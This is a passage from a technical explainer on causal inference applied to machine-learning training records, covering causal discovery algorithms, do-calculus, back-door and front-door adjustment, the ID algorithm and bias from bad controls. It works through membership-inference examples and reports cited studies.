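Some algorithms use tests of conditional independence instead of a score. The best known, PC, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the pair is independent given some set of other variables, then orients the colliders and any other connections whose direction follows from them. In the worked example, it would disconnect size from attack accuracy because they are independent given the gap. PC needs a significance level for its tests, and a stricter level usually leaves fewer connections. The BIC penalty similarly limits the number of connections in hill climbing. However, hill climbing compares whole graphs, while PC can carry one wrong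 test result into later decisions.

Both approaches usually rest on three assumptions, which Machlanski and colleagues set out:

| Assumption | Meaning | How training records might violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Markov condition | Variables that the graph d-separates are independent | The graph leaves out a real effect or a common cause |
| Faithfulness | Variables that are independent are d-separated in the graph | Two effects cancel, or one variable is computed from others |
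| No unrecorded common cause | The table includes every common cause of two variables in it | A software update changes both training and the attack |

The Markov condition is the least controversial assumption. Kugler and colleagues note that it holds if each variable is a function of its parents and its own independent noise. Some algorithms, including FoundCause and a variant of PC called FCI, allow for unrecorded common causes, but Etio's linear equations do not.

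Faithfulness can fail even when the records are correct. In one of Kugler and colleagues' examples, X₁ raises X₂ by one unit and X₃ by two, while X₂ lowers X₃ by one. If each variable has its own noise of equal variance, the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is zero. An algorithm that relies on correlations will then choose X₂ → X₁ ← X₃, which gets both arrows backwards and leaves out the effect of X₂ on X₃. If X₁ is model size, forbidding arrows into it would rule out this graph. Developers may create such cancellations deliberately, for example by regularising larger models more strongly to keep the gap the same.

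Variables computed from others cause a different violation. Training and test accuracy determine the gap between them exactly, so the gap is independent of attack accuracy given those two, whether or not the graph has an arrow from the gap to attack accuracy. If the table includes training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap, we can't tell from the records alone whether that arrow belongs in the graph.

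### An early test on fairness methods

The study of fairness methods by Ji and colleagues gives some idea of how stable fitted graphs are. They trained small neural networks on three datasets to predict people's income, reoffending and credit risk. In each dataset they tried to make the network fairer with respect to two attributes, such as sex and race, which gave six scenarios. They fitted a separate graph to each scenario using DiBS, a Bayesian algorithm that estimates how probable different graphs are. Every graph had 46 variables, including the strengths of the twelve fairness methods, the width of the network, and measures of accuracy, fairness and robustness.

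The six graphs averaged 138 arrows each, but only 14 arrows, about a tenth of a typical graph, appeared in all six. That is still far more than expected by chance, since six random graphs with that many arrows would almost never share even one. Two graphs from the same dataset overlapped by 30% to 50%.

Ji and colleagues reply that different datasets should give different graphs, because the relationships between such measures are complex and may change with the dataset, the network or the protected attribute. As they expected, graphs from the same dataset overlapped more. They also found the same broad pattern in all six graphs: methods that alter the training data affect properties of the data, which then affect the model's performance.

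The reply is reasonable, but unstable fitting would produce the same result. Two graphs from one dataset might overlap by only 40% because protecting race works differently from protecting sex, or because DiBS would give a different graph for any new batch of runs. Fitting two graphs to separate halves of the records from one scenario would help distinguish these explanations. The broad pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, since anyone who knows the pipeline could have predicted it.

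In the second check, six PhD students with experience in fairness or machine learning reviewed random 15-variable parts of each graph and marked arrows they thought were wrong or missing. Depending on the graph, they disputed 1.78% to 10.19% of the arrows, and the rate for arrows they marked as missing was 2.30% to 6.84%. Ji and colleagues conclude that the graphs are highly accurate.

These figures show only that the arrows looked plausible, not that they were correct. The students judged finished graphs instead of drawing their own, and it is easier to accept a suggested arrow than to think of one unprompted. They also accepted at least 89% of the arrows in each of the six graphs, although the graphs largely disagreed with each other. The students would probably have accepted many different graphs. The less likely explanation is that the graphs differ because the scenarios do, and that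 the students knew which effects occur in one scenario but not in another.

Ji and colleagues also used the graphs to choose combinations of fairness methods. In all six scenarios, their choices narrowed the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions more than a rival selection tool's choices did. When sex was the protected attribute in the reoffending data, the gap fell from 0.158 to 0.009 with their choices and to 0.041 with the rival tool's. The graphs may explain part of this advantage, but the rival tool could pick only one method at a time.

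Broad conclusions from these graphs are safer than detailed ones. Ji and colleagues count how often each measure causes a trade-off, and find 190 cases for measures on the training data and 38 for measures on the test data. Each count depends on particular arrows being present and pointing the right way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that DiBS may not always find the true graph, and suggest combining the results of several algorithms.

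### Accuracy when the true graph is known

Simulations can test an algorithm more directly, because the researcher knows the true graph. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested DiBS and three other algorithms based on neural networks. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. They did not penalise an algorithm for choosing an equivalent graph. DiBS scored 0.85 with 5 variables, 0.61 with 10 and 0.23 with 30. These scores don't carry over exactly to Ji and colleagues' graphs. Those graphs had 46 variables, but Ji and colleagues had set the strength of some methods in their records themselves, which should make the task easier.

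A better search method would not fix this. In another experiment, Olko and colleagues used only five variables, trained separate networks for every possible set of parents, and scored every possible graph. Even with 8,000 rows, about a quarter of the arrows were wrong on average. The method found the right equivalence class for 34 of 90 systems with 2,500 rows and 35 of 90 with 8,000 rows.

Olko and colleagues blame near-violations of faithfulness. Effects rarely cancel exactly, but they often nearly cancel, leaving a weak dependence that looks like independence in a finite table. A stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, requires every dependence that the graph implies to have a partial correlation above some threshold λ. Only about half of simulated systems with six variables and few arrows met this condition for λ = 0.03, and a fifth for λ = 0.1. With 100 rows, adding an arrow improves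 BIC only if the partial correlation is above about 0.21. Hill climbing on 100 configurations would therefore probably miss at least one dependence in most systems of this kind.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, with 1,000 rows of data for each. An arrow counts as correct in its F1 score only if it points in the right direction.

| Method | Approach | Average F1 |
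|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | Neural network trained on simulated systems | 0.59 |
| GIES | Greedy search for a good score | 0.51 |
| PC | Tests of conditional independence | 0.29 |
| Control | Regressions with the variables in random order | 0.24 |

GIES is the closest of these to Etio's hill climbing, and its result is respectable but far from reliable. Most methods did worse on systems where scientific formulas fix some variables exactly than on simulated everyday processes. This is consistent with the problem with the accuracy gap, although the two groups of systems also differ in other ways. More rows also helped. With 30 variables, the best method scored 0.43 with 100 rows, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Each row of a training study can require several training runs, so many such studies will have closer to 100 rows.

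Methods that succeed in simulations may not do as well on real data either. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, FoundCause fell to 0.21, and the best method using only observational data scored 0.39. Some of the published graphs may be wrong, since they are based partly on expert opinion.

None of these benchmarks used training records, and most ran the algorithms without rules. A study with few variables, clear tiers and many required or forbidden arrows should do better. But much of its accuracy would then come from the rules, and the records would be used only to infer the remaining arrows.

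### Drawing the graph by hand

A researcher can also draw the whole graph from knowledge of the system. Others can then see the reason for each arrow and dispute it. The drawback is that a researcher who believes overfitting causes leakage will draw that arrow.

Expert graphs can also fit real data badly. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda and Baidya, 2026) tested an expert graph linking corporate actions to items in company accounts, using data from 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. After adjusting for the other causes in the graph, the pairs that experts had marked as directly linked did not stand out from the rest, as they should have. The graph could be wrong, but 40 of the 71 types of action also had too few cases to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Training logs may have the same weakness if developers rarely depart from their usual settings.

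Language models may not be a reliable substitute for experts in building the graph. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify confounders in a well-known heart-drug trial. When asked directly, the models were more likely to choose variables that experts had removed from their graph than variables the experts had added. Today's models are far more capable and may do better. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) raises an objection that applies to better models too. Once a language model has helped to build a graph, it is hard to tell which arrows rest on data and which on patterns in text. For the leakage question, the claim under test is that overfitting causes leakage, and that text includes many papers making the same claim.

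A search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that fitted a causal graph to language-model training runs. The closest was the experiment with artificial languages by Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, who specified their graph by hand. In their graph, the automaton affects the training text, the text affects the trained model, and both the model and the automaton affect measured performance. They could be confident in these arrows because they had built every stage of the process.

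## The three rules that turn an intervention into observed probabilities

The researcher's question is about an intervention, written with the do-operator, but the records contain only observations. The three rules of do-calculus let the researcher replace an expression that contains a do with an equal expression when the causal graph meets certain conditions. If these replacements remove every do, the result is an estimand, a formula in observed probabilities that equals the causal effect if the graph is right.

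An effect with such a formula is identified. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as identified, given a graph, if any two sets of equations that fit the graph and produce the same observed probabilities also produce the same effect. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know the equations.

### The rules

In all three rules, Y is the outcome, X is what the researcher has already set, W is what they have observed, and Z is what the rule acts on. Each letter can stand for several variables, and X and W can be empty. Every rule requires that X and W together d-separate Y from Z. The rules differ in which arrows the researcher removes from the graph before checking this.

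Rule 1 drops an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Before checking, the researcher removes all arrows into X. This gives the graph as it stands after the intervention, so rule 1 is ordinary d-separation applied to that graph. In the four-variable leakage graph, for example,

P(size | do(gap), data) = P(size | do(gap))

If someone sets the gap, knowing the amount of training data doesn't help predict the model's size. The equation would be false without the do-operator, because the gap is a collider between the amount of training data and the model's size.

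Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Here the researcher removes the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. The only paths that can still connect Z to Y are back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into Z. If X and W block all of these, any remaining association between Z and Y comes from the effect of Z, so it doesn't matter whether someone set Z or only observed it. In the leakage graph, model size and training-set size block both back-door paths from the gap, which gives

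P(attack accuracy | do(gap), size, data) = P(attack accuracy | gap, size, data)

Rule 3 drops an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The researcher first removes the arrows into X, and then the arrows into each variable in Z that isn't an ancestor of a variable in W. One variable is an ancestor of another if you can get from the first to the second by following the arrows left after the first step. If the condition holds, setting Z makes no difference to Y. For example, P(size | do(gap)) = P(size), because changing a model's gap doesn't change how many parameters it has.

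The exception for ancestors prevents a mistake that is easy to make with the chain size → gap → attack accuracy. Suppose we know how well an attack worked and want to guess the model's size. In ordinary records a successful attack suggests a wide gap, which suggests a large model. But if someone set the gap, the attack's success only reflects the value they chose, so it is no longer evidence about size:

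P(size | do(gap), attack accuracy) = P(size)

Rule 3 doesn't allow the researcher to drop the do here, which would give the wrong result, P(size | attack accuracy). The gap is an ancestor of attack accuracy, so the arrow from size to gap stays and keeps the two connected. If the researcher removed that arrow, size would have no connections left, and the rule would seem to allow the step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* gives an equivalent version of the rules that makes the reason clearer. It adds a switch to the graph for each variable someone might set, with an arrow from the switch to that variable. When the switch is off, the variable's usual causes determine its value. Otherwise, the switch does. Rule 3 then requires that X and W d-separate Y from the switch in the graph without arrows into X. In the chain, the gap is a collider between its switch and model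 size. Attack accuracy is a descendant of the gap, so observing attack accuracy opens the path between the switch and model size.

Rules 2 and 3 are enough on their own. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012), a 2006 conference paper, points out that whenever rule 1 applies, a researcher can get the same result by using rule 2 to turn the observation into an intervention and then rule 3 to remove that intervention.

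### Deriving back-door adjustment

Adjustment means comparing outcomes within each level of other variables, then averaging the results weighted by how common each level is. From here on, X is the treatment, Y is the outcome and Z is the set of variables to adjust for. Adjustment yields the causal effect if no variable in Z is a descendant of X and Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Pearl calls these two conditions the back-door criterion.

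The derivation starts by splitting the outcome by the values of Z, which is ordinary probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Since Z blocks every back-door path, rule 2 turns the first do into an observation:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x))

Rule 3 removes the remaining do. Once the arrows into X are gone, every path from X starts with an arrow out of X. To reach a variable that isn't a descendant of X, the path has to pass through a collider, which blocks it. Setting X therefore doesn't change Z:

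P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For the leakage graph, this is the same sum over model size and training-set size that the truncated factorisation gives. But unlike the truncated factorisation, the back-door criterion doesn't require records of every parent of the treatment. For example, if developers choose a learning rate based on model size and don't record it, and it affects attacks only through the gap, then it is an unrecorded parent of the gap. Adjusting for size still blocks the back-door path gap ← learning rate ← size → attack accuracy.

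Several sets of variables may satisfy the criterion. They all give the same answer with unlimited data, but they may not with a limited table. *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (Noda and Isozaki, 2025) gives an example with 301 rows, only one of which has both X = 0 and Z = 0. The outcome in that row is 0, so the estimated probability of a positive outcome for that combination is 0, although it is 0.6 to 0.8 for the others. Since Z = 0 in a third of the rows, the formula gives this one row a third of the weight. Noda and Isozaki recommend choosing the valid set least correlated with the treatment, which makes such nearly empty combinations less likely.

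Do-calculus usually turns a causal question into an average of several conditional probabilities. Except by coincidence, the result equals P(y | x) only when no back-door path is open. For the effect of model size in the leakage graph, there are no back-door paths, so rule 2 removes the do in one step. Baluta and colleagues describe do-calculus as translating a causal question into a conditional probability, which is exactly right in this case.

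### Adjustment with numbers

In this invented example, model size is again the only confounder.

| | Share of all models | Share with a wide gap | Attack accuracy, narrow gap | Attack accuracy, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Large models | 50% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Of the models with a wide gap, 80% are large, and of those with a narrow gap, 20% are. The raw averages are therefore

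wide gap: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

narrow gap: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54

and the raw difference is 0.22. The adjustment formula weights the two sizes equally:

do(wide gap): 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70

do(narrow gap): 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60

The effect of widening the gap is 0.10. Rule 3 accounts for the change in weights. Observing a wide gap raises the probability that a model is large from 50% to 80%, but setting a wide gap leaves it at 50%.

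The other 0.12 of the raw difference comes from model size. Large models are 60 percentage points more common among models with a wide gap, and attacks on large models are 0.20 more accurate at any given gap, so their product is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

In this table, widening the gap adds 0.10 to attack accuracy for both sizes, so any mix of sizes would give the same effect. If large models with a wide gap had an attack accuracy of 0.90, the effect would be 0.20 for large models, 0.10 for small ones and 0.15 on average. A developer who trains only large models would want the effect conditional on that size, which is 0.20.

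### Deriving the front-door formula

Adjustment requires a recorded variable on every open back-door path. Suppose a researcher is comparing published classifiers, some trained for a long time (X = 1) and some stopped early (X = 0). The outcome Y is the share of training examples that an attack identifies. Developers who care about privacy tend to stop early, and they also round the probabilities their models output, which makes attacks harder. Nobody recorded how much each developer cares about privacy, and nothing else in the records blocks the back-door path from training time to the outcome.

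The researcher did record whether each model's accuracy gap was wide (M = 1) or narrow (M = 0). Mild rounding doesn't change which class a model ranks first, so concern for privacy affects the gap only through training time. Suppose also that training time affects the attack only through the gap. The graph is then X → M → Y, with a hidden common cause of X and Y. It meets the three conditions of Pearl's front-door criterion:

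- M lies on every directed path from X to Y.
- No back-door path from X to M is open.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The front-door formula combines the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y. The effect of X on M is simple. The only back-door path from X to M goes through the hidden cause and then Y, where two arrows meet, so it is already blocked. Rule 2 gives

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

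For the effect of M on Y, the back-door path runs from M to X, then through the hidden cause to Y. X blocks this path and isn't a descendant of M, so the researcher can adjust for it:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

To put the two together, the researcher splits the outcome by the values of M:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x))

The term P(y | do(x), m) still contains a do, and no rule removes it directly. The solution is to add a second do first. Without the arrows into X and out of M, no path connects M to Y, so rule 2 allows the exchange in the other direction:

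P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m))

With M set, X has no way left to affect Y, so rule 3 drops do(x):

P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m))

Substituting the earlier results gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here x is the value that someone sets, while x′ runs over the values that X took in the records.

To apply the formula, suppose half of the classifiers stopped early. The last two columns give the share of training examples the attack identified.

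| | Share with a wide gap | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early (X = 0) | 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trained for a long time (X = 1) | 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The raw average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 for long training and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 for early stopping, a difference of 0.32. For the front-door formula, the researcher first averages each of the last two columns over the two training times:

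do(wide gap): 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

do(narrow gap): 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4

and then weights these results by how often each training time leads to each gap:

do(long training): 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

do(early stopping): 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The effect of long training is 0.12. Multiplying the two parts gives the same number, since long training makes a wide gap 60 percentage points more likely and a wide gap adds 0.2. Under the formula, the remaining 0.20 of the raw difference is due to the hidden cause.

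### Why full mediation is rarely credible

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that training time affects attacks only through the gap. In the table, the fraction of training examples that attacks identify is 0.2 higher after long training than after early stopping, even when the gap is the same. This could be because developers who train for longer care less about privacy, or because long training makes attacks easier without changing the gap. If half of this difference were a direct effect of long training, the total effect would be 0.22 instead of 0.12.

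Full mediation is also the one condition that a researcher can't relax. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) shows that the formula sometimes remains correct when the other two conditions fail. But if any directed path from X to Y avoids M, the formula gives the wrong answer for at least one probability distribution that fits the graph. The proof uses an extreme case in which X affects Y only through a path that avoids M, so the formula gives an effect of zero however large the true effect is.

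This assumption is rarely credible in training, because the gap reflects only part of what training changes. For example, a longer run can make a model more confident about its training examples without changing its accuracy. The finished model as a whole is a better mediator, because a training setting can hardly affect an attack except through the model. But the formula would then require attack results for the same finished network after both long and short training, and no log contains those.

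The assumption that the treatment X affects the outcome Y only through the mediator M is difficult to test. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) proposes checking whether X and Y are independent given M. Independence would jointly support the assumptions that X has no direct effect on Y and that the effect through M is identified. But a hidden common cause of X and Y also makes them dependent given M, so the test would normally fail in the cases where a researcher needs the front-door formula.

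Researchers in other fields seldom use the formula either. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes it as virtually absent from the social sciences, probably because its requirements are hard to meet. But *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) cites six studies as evidence that it can give reliable estimates in practice. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes an application that estimated how sending an additional mobile stroke unit affects patients three months later. The mediator was the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment. This mediator is more plausible than the accuracy gap, since faster treatment is the main purpose of such a unit.

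According to the same paper, even without full mediation, the formula gives the part of the effect that passes through the mediator if a different assumption holds. In the example, 0.12 would then be the part of long training's effect that comes from a wider gap. The assumption concerns how a model would turn out under two incompatible interventions at once, so no experiment can check it directly.

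### Soundness and completeness

Do-calculus is sound, meaning that any formula derived with the rules equals the causal effect in every set of equations that fits the graph. Pearl proved this in 1995. It is also complete, meaning that if an effect is identified, the rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive a formula for it. Pearl suspected this in the 1990s but left it unproven. Huang and Valtorta proved it in 2006, and Shpitser and Pearl (2006) proved it independently in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*.

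The rules are complete, so if no sequence of them removes every *do*, no other derivation from the same assumptions and data will work, and the researcher needs stronger assumptions or different data. But the rules themselves don't show whether an effect is identified, as Tikka and Karvanen (2018) note in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, so a researcher who has tried twenty sequences without success can't tell whether another would work.

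### The ID algorithm

The ID algorithm solves this problem. It takes the graph, the treatment and the outcome, and either returns a formula or reports that none exists. It relies on c-components, the largest groups of variables connected by hidden common causes, directly or in a chain. In the front-door graph, X and Y form one c-component because they share a hidden cause, and M forms another by itself.

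The joint probability of all the observed variables is a product with one factor for each C-component. Each factor describes how the variables in that component would behave if someone set all the other variables, and a researcher can compute it from the records. The algorithm can therefore break a question into smaller ones. It has seven lines, and at each step it carries out the first line whose condition holds.

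| Line | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No treatments are left | Sum over everything except the outcome and stop |
| 2 | Some variables are not ancestors of the outcome | Remove them |
| 3 | Some variables cannot affect the outcome once the treatment is set | Treat them as set too |
| 4 | Without the treatments, the graph has several c-components | Solve each one separately, multiply the results and sum over any variable that is neither treatment nor outcome |
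| 5 | The whole graph, including the treatments, is one c-component | Report failure |
| 6 | The variables other than the treatments form a complete c-component of the graph | Write their probabilities as a product, sum over everything except the outcome and stop |
| 7 | The variables other than the treatments belong to a larger c-component | Continue with only the larger c-component |

*On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) traces these steps on the front-door graph. Removing the treatment X leaves M and Y, which share no hidden cause, so line 4 of the algorithm splits the question into two parts.

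For M, line 2 removes Y, which isn't an ancestor of M, and line 6 returns P(m | x). For Y, line 7 restricts the problem to the c-component containing X and Y, holds M fixed, and forms the product P(x) P(y | x, m). In this smaller graph, X is no longer an ancestor of Y, because its only directed path to Y went through M. Line 2 therefore sums over X, and line 1 returns the result. Multiplying the two answers and summing over M gives the front-door formula.

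The algorithm is also fast. By Lodato and colleagues' limit, it takes at most 102 steps on a graph with ten variables. But its formulas can be awkward to use on larger graphs, where they may contain sums inside ratios inside further sums. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* mentions an argument that this is sometimes a reason to prefer the front-door criterion.

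*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012), another conference paper from 2006, extends the algorithm to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of the gap among large models only. The extended algorithm uses rule 2 to turn as many of the observed conditions as possible into interventions, then applies the original algorithm. The rules are also complete for these questions.

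### The graph as an assumption

Soundness and completeness both take the graph as given. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) treats it as an input that comes from a human expert or from experiments. If the graph is wrong, a correct derivation can still give a false answer. Pearl acknowledges that observational studies usually can't test the assumptions in the graph.

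The guarantees also assume that the researcher knows the observed probabilities exactly, as if from an unlimited number of runs. Huang and Valtorta's definition of identification also requires that every combination of observed values can occur. A graph that includes training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them violates this requirement, because any two determine the third.

Wu and Robeva see the main practical weakness of the complete algorithms as that they need a fully specified graph. The back-door and front-door criteria require less knowledge of the graph. For example, a researcher who adjusts for size needs to know that size blocks the back-door paths, but not how everything else in the graph is connected.

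When it is unclear whether an arrow exists, including it is safer, because any formula that works with the arrow also works without it. Pearl points out that adding an arrow can make an effect impossible to identify, but can never make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. Graphs fitted to few runs need care because they tend to have too few arrows. The ID algorithm may return a simple formula for such a graph only because the fitting algorithm missed an effect.

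The records from the front-door example show how much depends on the graph. The three graphs below fit those records equally well.

| Graph | Formula | Effect of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause, and training time acts only through the gap | Front-door | 0.12 |
| The gap affects both training time and the attack, with no hidden cause | Adjustment for the gap | 0.20 |
| Training time acts through the gap and directly, with no hidden cause | Raw difference | 0.32 |

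Each number is correct for its graph. Background knowledge rules out the middle graph, because a model's final gap comes after the decision to stop training. To choose between the other two, the researcher would need to find out how much each developer cares about privacy, or run an experiment that assigns training time at random.

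## Controlling for the wrong variables

A training log may have dozens of columns, and researchers may want to adjust for all of them because a missed confounder biases the estimate. Some experts have recommended something close to this. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) quotes the statistician Donald Rubin, who called it unscientific to leave out observed variables. It also cites a 2007 article in a leading medical journal that advised including whatever predicts the treatment.

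Over-controlling means adjusting for a variable that should be left alone, which removes part of the effect from the estimate or adds bias. A common textbook rule, meant to prevent this, allows adjustment only for variables that were fixed before the treatment. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses 18 small graphs to show that this rule is wrong, because adjusting for some earlier variables adds bias and adjusting for some later ones is harmless or even helpful.

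### Adjusting for a mediator

In the invented table that illustrated back-door adjustment, 80% of large models and 20% of small ones had a wide gap. The average attack accuracy for each size is therefore

large models: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.78

small models: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52

Nothing in that graph affects size, so the raw difference of 0.26 is the total effect of size. A researcher who adjusts for the gap compares large and small models with the same gap and gets only 0.20. The missing 0.06 passes through the gap, because a large model is 60 percentage points more likely to have a wide gap, and a wide gap adds 0.10.

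A regression on both variables would give coefficients of 0.10 for the gap and 0.20 for size. Only the 0.10 is a total effect, so the two questions need different adjustments.

Baluta and colleagues show the same error in their leakage records. Adjusting for network size reasonably corrected the gap's apparent effect from 0.47 to 0.30, but adjusting for the gap reduces the apparent effect of size from 0.36 to 0.08. Someone who took 0.08 as the total effect would conclude that a smaller network is hardly any safer. These numbers are best treated as an illustration, because the paper's fuller analysis puts the effect of size at 0.15.

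The smaller number can still be useful, because it may answer a different question. The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when someone changes the treatment and also holds the mediator at a fixed value:

CDE = E[Y | do(large), do(gap = g)] − E[Y | do(small), do(gap = g)]

A developer who plans to regularise every model until its gap is 10 points would want this effect, because size could no longer widen the gap. A researcher who suspects that large networks leak by storing individual examples, whatever their gap, would want it too. But a developer who will train a larger network and accept whatever gap results needs the total effect.

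To estimate a direct effect, the researcher also has to adjust for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, such as training-set size in the four-variable leakage graph. Adjusting for the gap alone opens the path model size → gap ← training-set size → attack accuracy. Among models with the same gap, the larger ones tend to have been trained on more data. If more data also directly protects against attacks, large models will look safer than they are.

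Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for this error in a linear model where the treatment has no direct effect and every variable has unit variance:

false direct effect = −abc / (1 − a²)

Here a is the effect of model size on the gap, b is the effect of training-set size on the gap, and c is the direct effect of training-set size on attack accuracy. With invented values of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, the result is −0.19, so larger models would appear less vulnerable to attacks even though model size has no direct effect on attack accuracy. The 0.08 in the leakage records could be too low for the same reason, unless the runs compared had the same amount of data.

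Adjusting for a variable that the mediator affects biases the estimate in a similar way. Suppose size affects attacks only through the gap, and the log contains only a noisy measurement of the gap from a small test set. If the true gap has a correlation of 0.6 with size and 0.8 with the measured gap, then after adjusting for the measured gap, the estimated effect of size is only 47% of the true effect. This happens even if the measurement doesn't affect the attack.

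Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment doesn't cause bias if that consequence has no other connection to the outcome. For example, larger models use more electricity, but using more electricity doesn't make them easier to attack. Adjusting for electricity use would only make the estimate less precise, because it would leave less variation in model size to learn from.

### Selecting on a collider

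Researchers often hold a collider fixed without meaning to, because their records include only some of the runs. A team may delete runs that crashed, and outsiders see only the models that companies publish.

In another invented example, a team starts 400 runs with a high or low learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Half the runs at each rate use clean data and half use mislabelled data. Attack accuracy is 0.60 with clean data and 0.80 with mislabelled data at both learning rates. But a high learning rate makes training unstable, especially on mislabelled data.

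| Learning rate | Finished runs, clean data | Finished runs, mislabelled data | Mean attack accuracy of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.70 |
| High | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.65 |

Among the finished runs, a high learning rate appears to reduce attack accuracy by 5 points. If every run had finished, average attack accuracy would have been 0.70 at both rates. The difference arises because looking only at finished runs conditions on a collider, finishing, on the path learning rate → finished ← label quality → attack accuracy. If the team recorded label quality, adjusting for it removes the error. Otherwise, the team can't detect the error from the finished runs alone.

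Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this explains a puzzle in epidemiology. Babies of smokers are more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses. If a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, there must be some other reason for it, such as malnutrition, and that reason may be more dangerous than smoking.

Selection can also depend on the outcome. If companies publish only models that pass a privacy audit, the sample excludes the models that leak most, and anything that causes leaks will probably seem less harmful than it is. Records of men's heights in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States may have a similar problem. Average height in these records fell while economic conditions and childhood nutrition improved. Many of the records describe soldiers, and taller men may have had better opportunities outside the army,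 so the fall may partly reflect who enlisted.

Records of published models alone can still show whether a treatment has an effect. If there is no confounding, and the treatment affects publication only through the outcome, then a treatment with no effect will have no association with the outcome among published models. An association is therefore evidence of an effect, but not a reliable guide to the effect's size.

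Colliders can also come before the treatment. Suppose a laboratory's budget affects both the size of its models and the number of engineers it employs. Laboratories that care about privacy also hire more engineers, and their models leak less. The number of engineers is then a collider between budget and concern for privacy. A researcher can estimate the effect of model size on leakage correctly without adjusting for the number of engineers. Adjusting for it biases the estimate by opening a path from model size through budget and concern for privacy to leakage. Cinelli and colleagues call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

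M-bias may be small. If each of the four arrows in the path has a strength of 0.5, the formula for M-bias gives an error of 0.07 standard deviations. But if the number of engineers also affects leakage directly, adjusting for the number of engineers opens one non-causal path, and not adjusting leaves another open. The researcher can't tell from the graph alone which error is larger.

Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can sometimes correct selection bias. Suppose larger models cost more to train, and companies are more likely to publish expensive models. Suppose also that well-known laboratories publish more of their models and protect them better. Among published models, the path size → cost → published ← reputation → attack accuracy is open. Adjusting for cost closes it without blocking any of the effect of size, because cost has no effect on attack accuracy. In a linear model,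 this recovers the whole effect.

### Bias amplification

Controlling for some variables does harm only when a confounder is unmeasured. Suppose a company's log records training time X and attack accuracy Y. Developers who are indifferent to privacy train for longer and also do less to protect their models, but nobody recorded this indifference, U. The log also records I, the amount of idle computing power when the run began. More idle power allows longer training but has no other connection to leakage. Statisticians call a variable like I an instrument.

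Let I, U and a random disturbance e be independent, each with a variance of 1, and suppose that training time has no effect on attacks:

X = 2I + U + e

Y = gU

Here g is the strength of U's effect on attack accuracy. The correct slope of Y on X is zero. The slope in the records is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is g whether or not the researcher adjusts for I, but the variance changes:

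without adjusting for I: g / (4 + 1 + 1) = g/6

adjusting for I: g / (1 + 1) = g/2

Adjusting for I therefore triples the error. Pearl shows that in any linear model of this form, adjusting for an instrument multiplies the confounding bias by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the instrument and the treatment. Here r² is 4/6, so the factor is 3.

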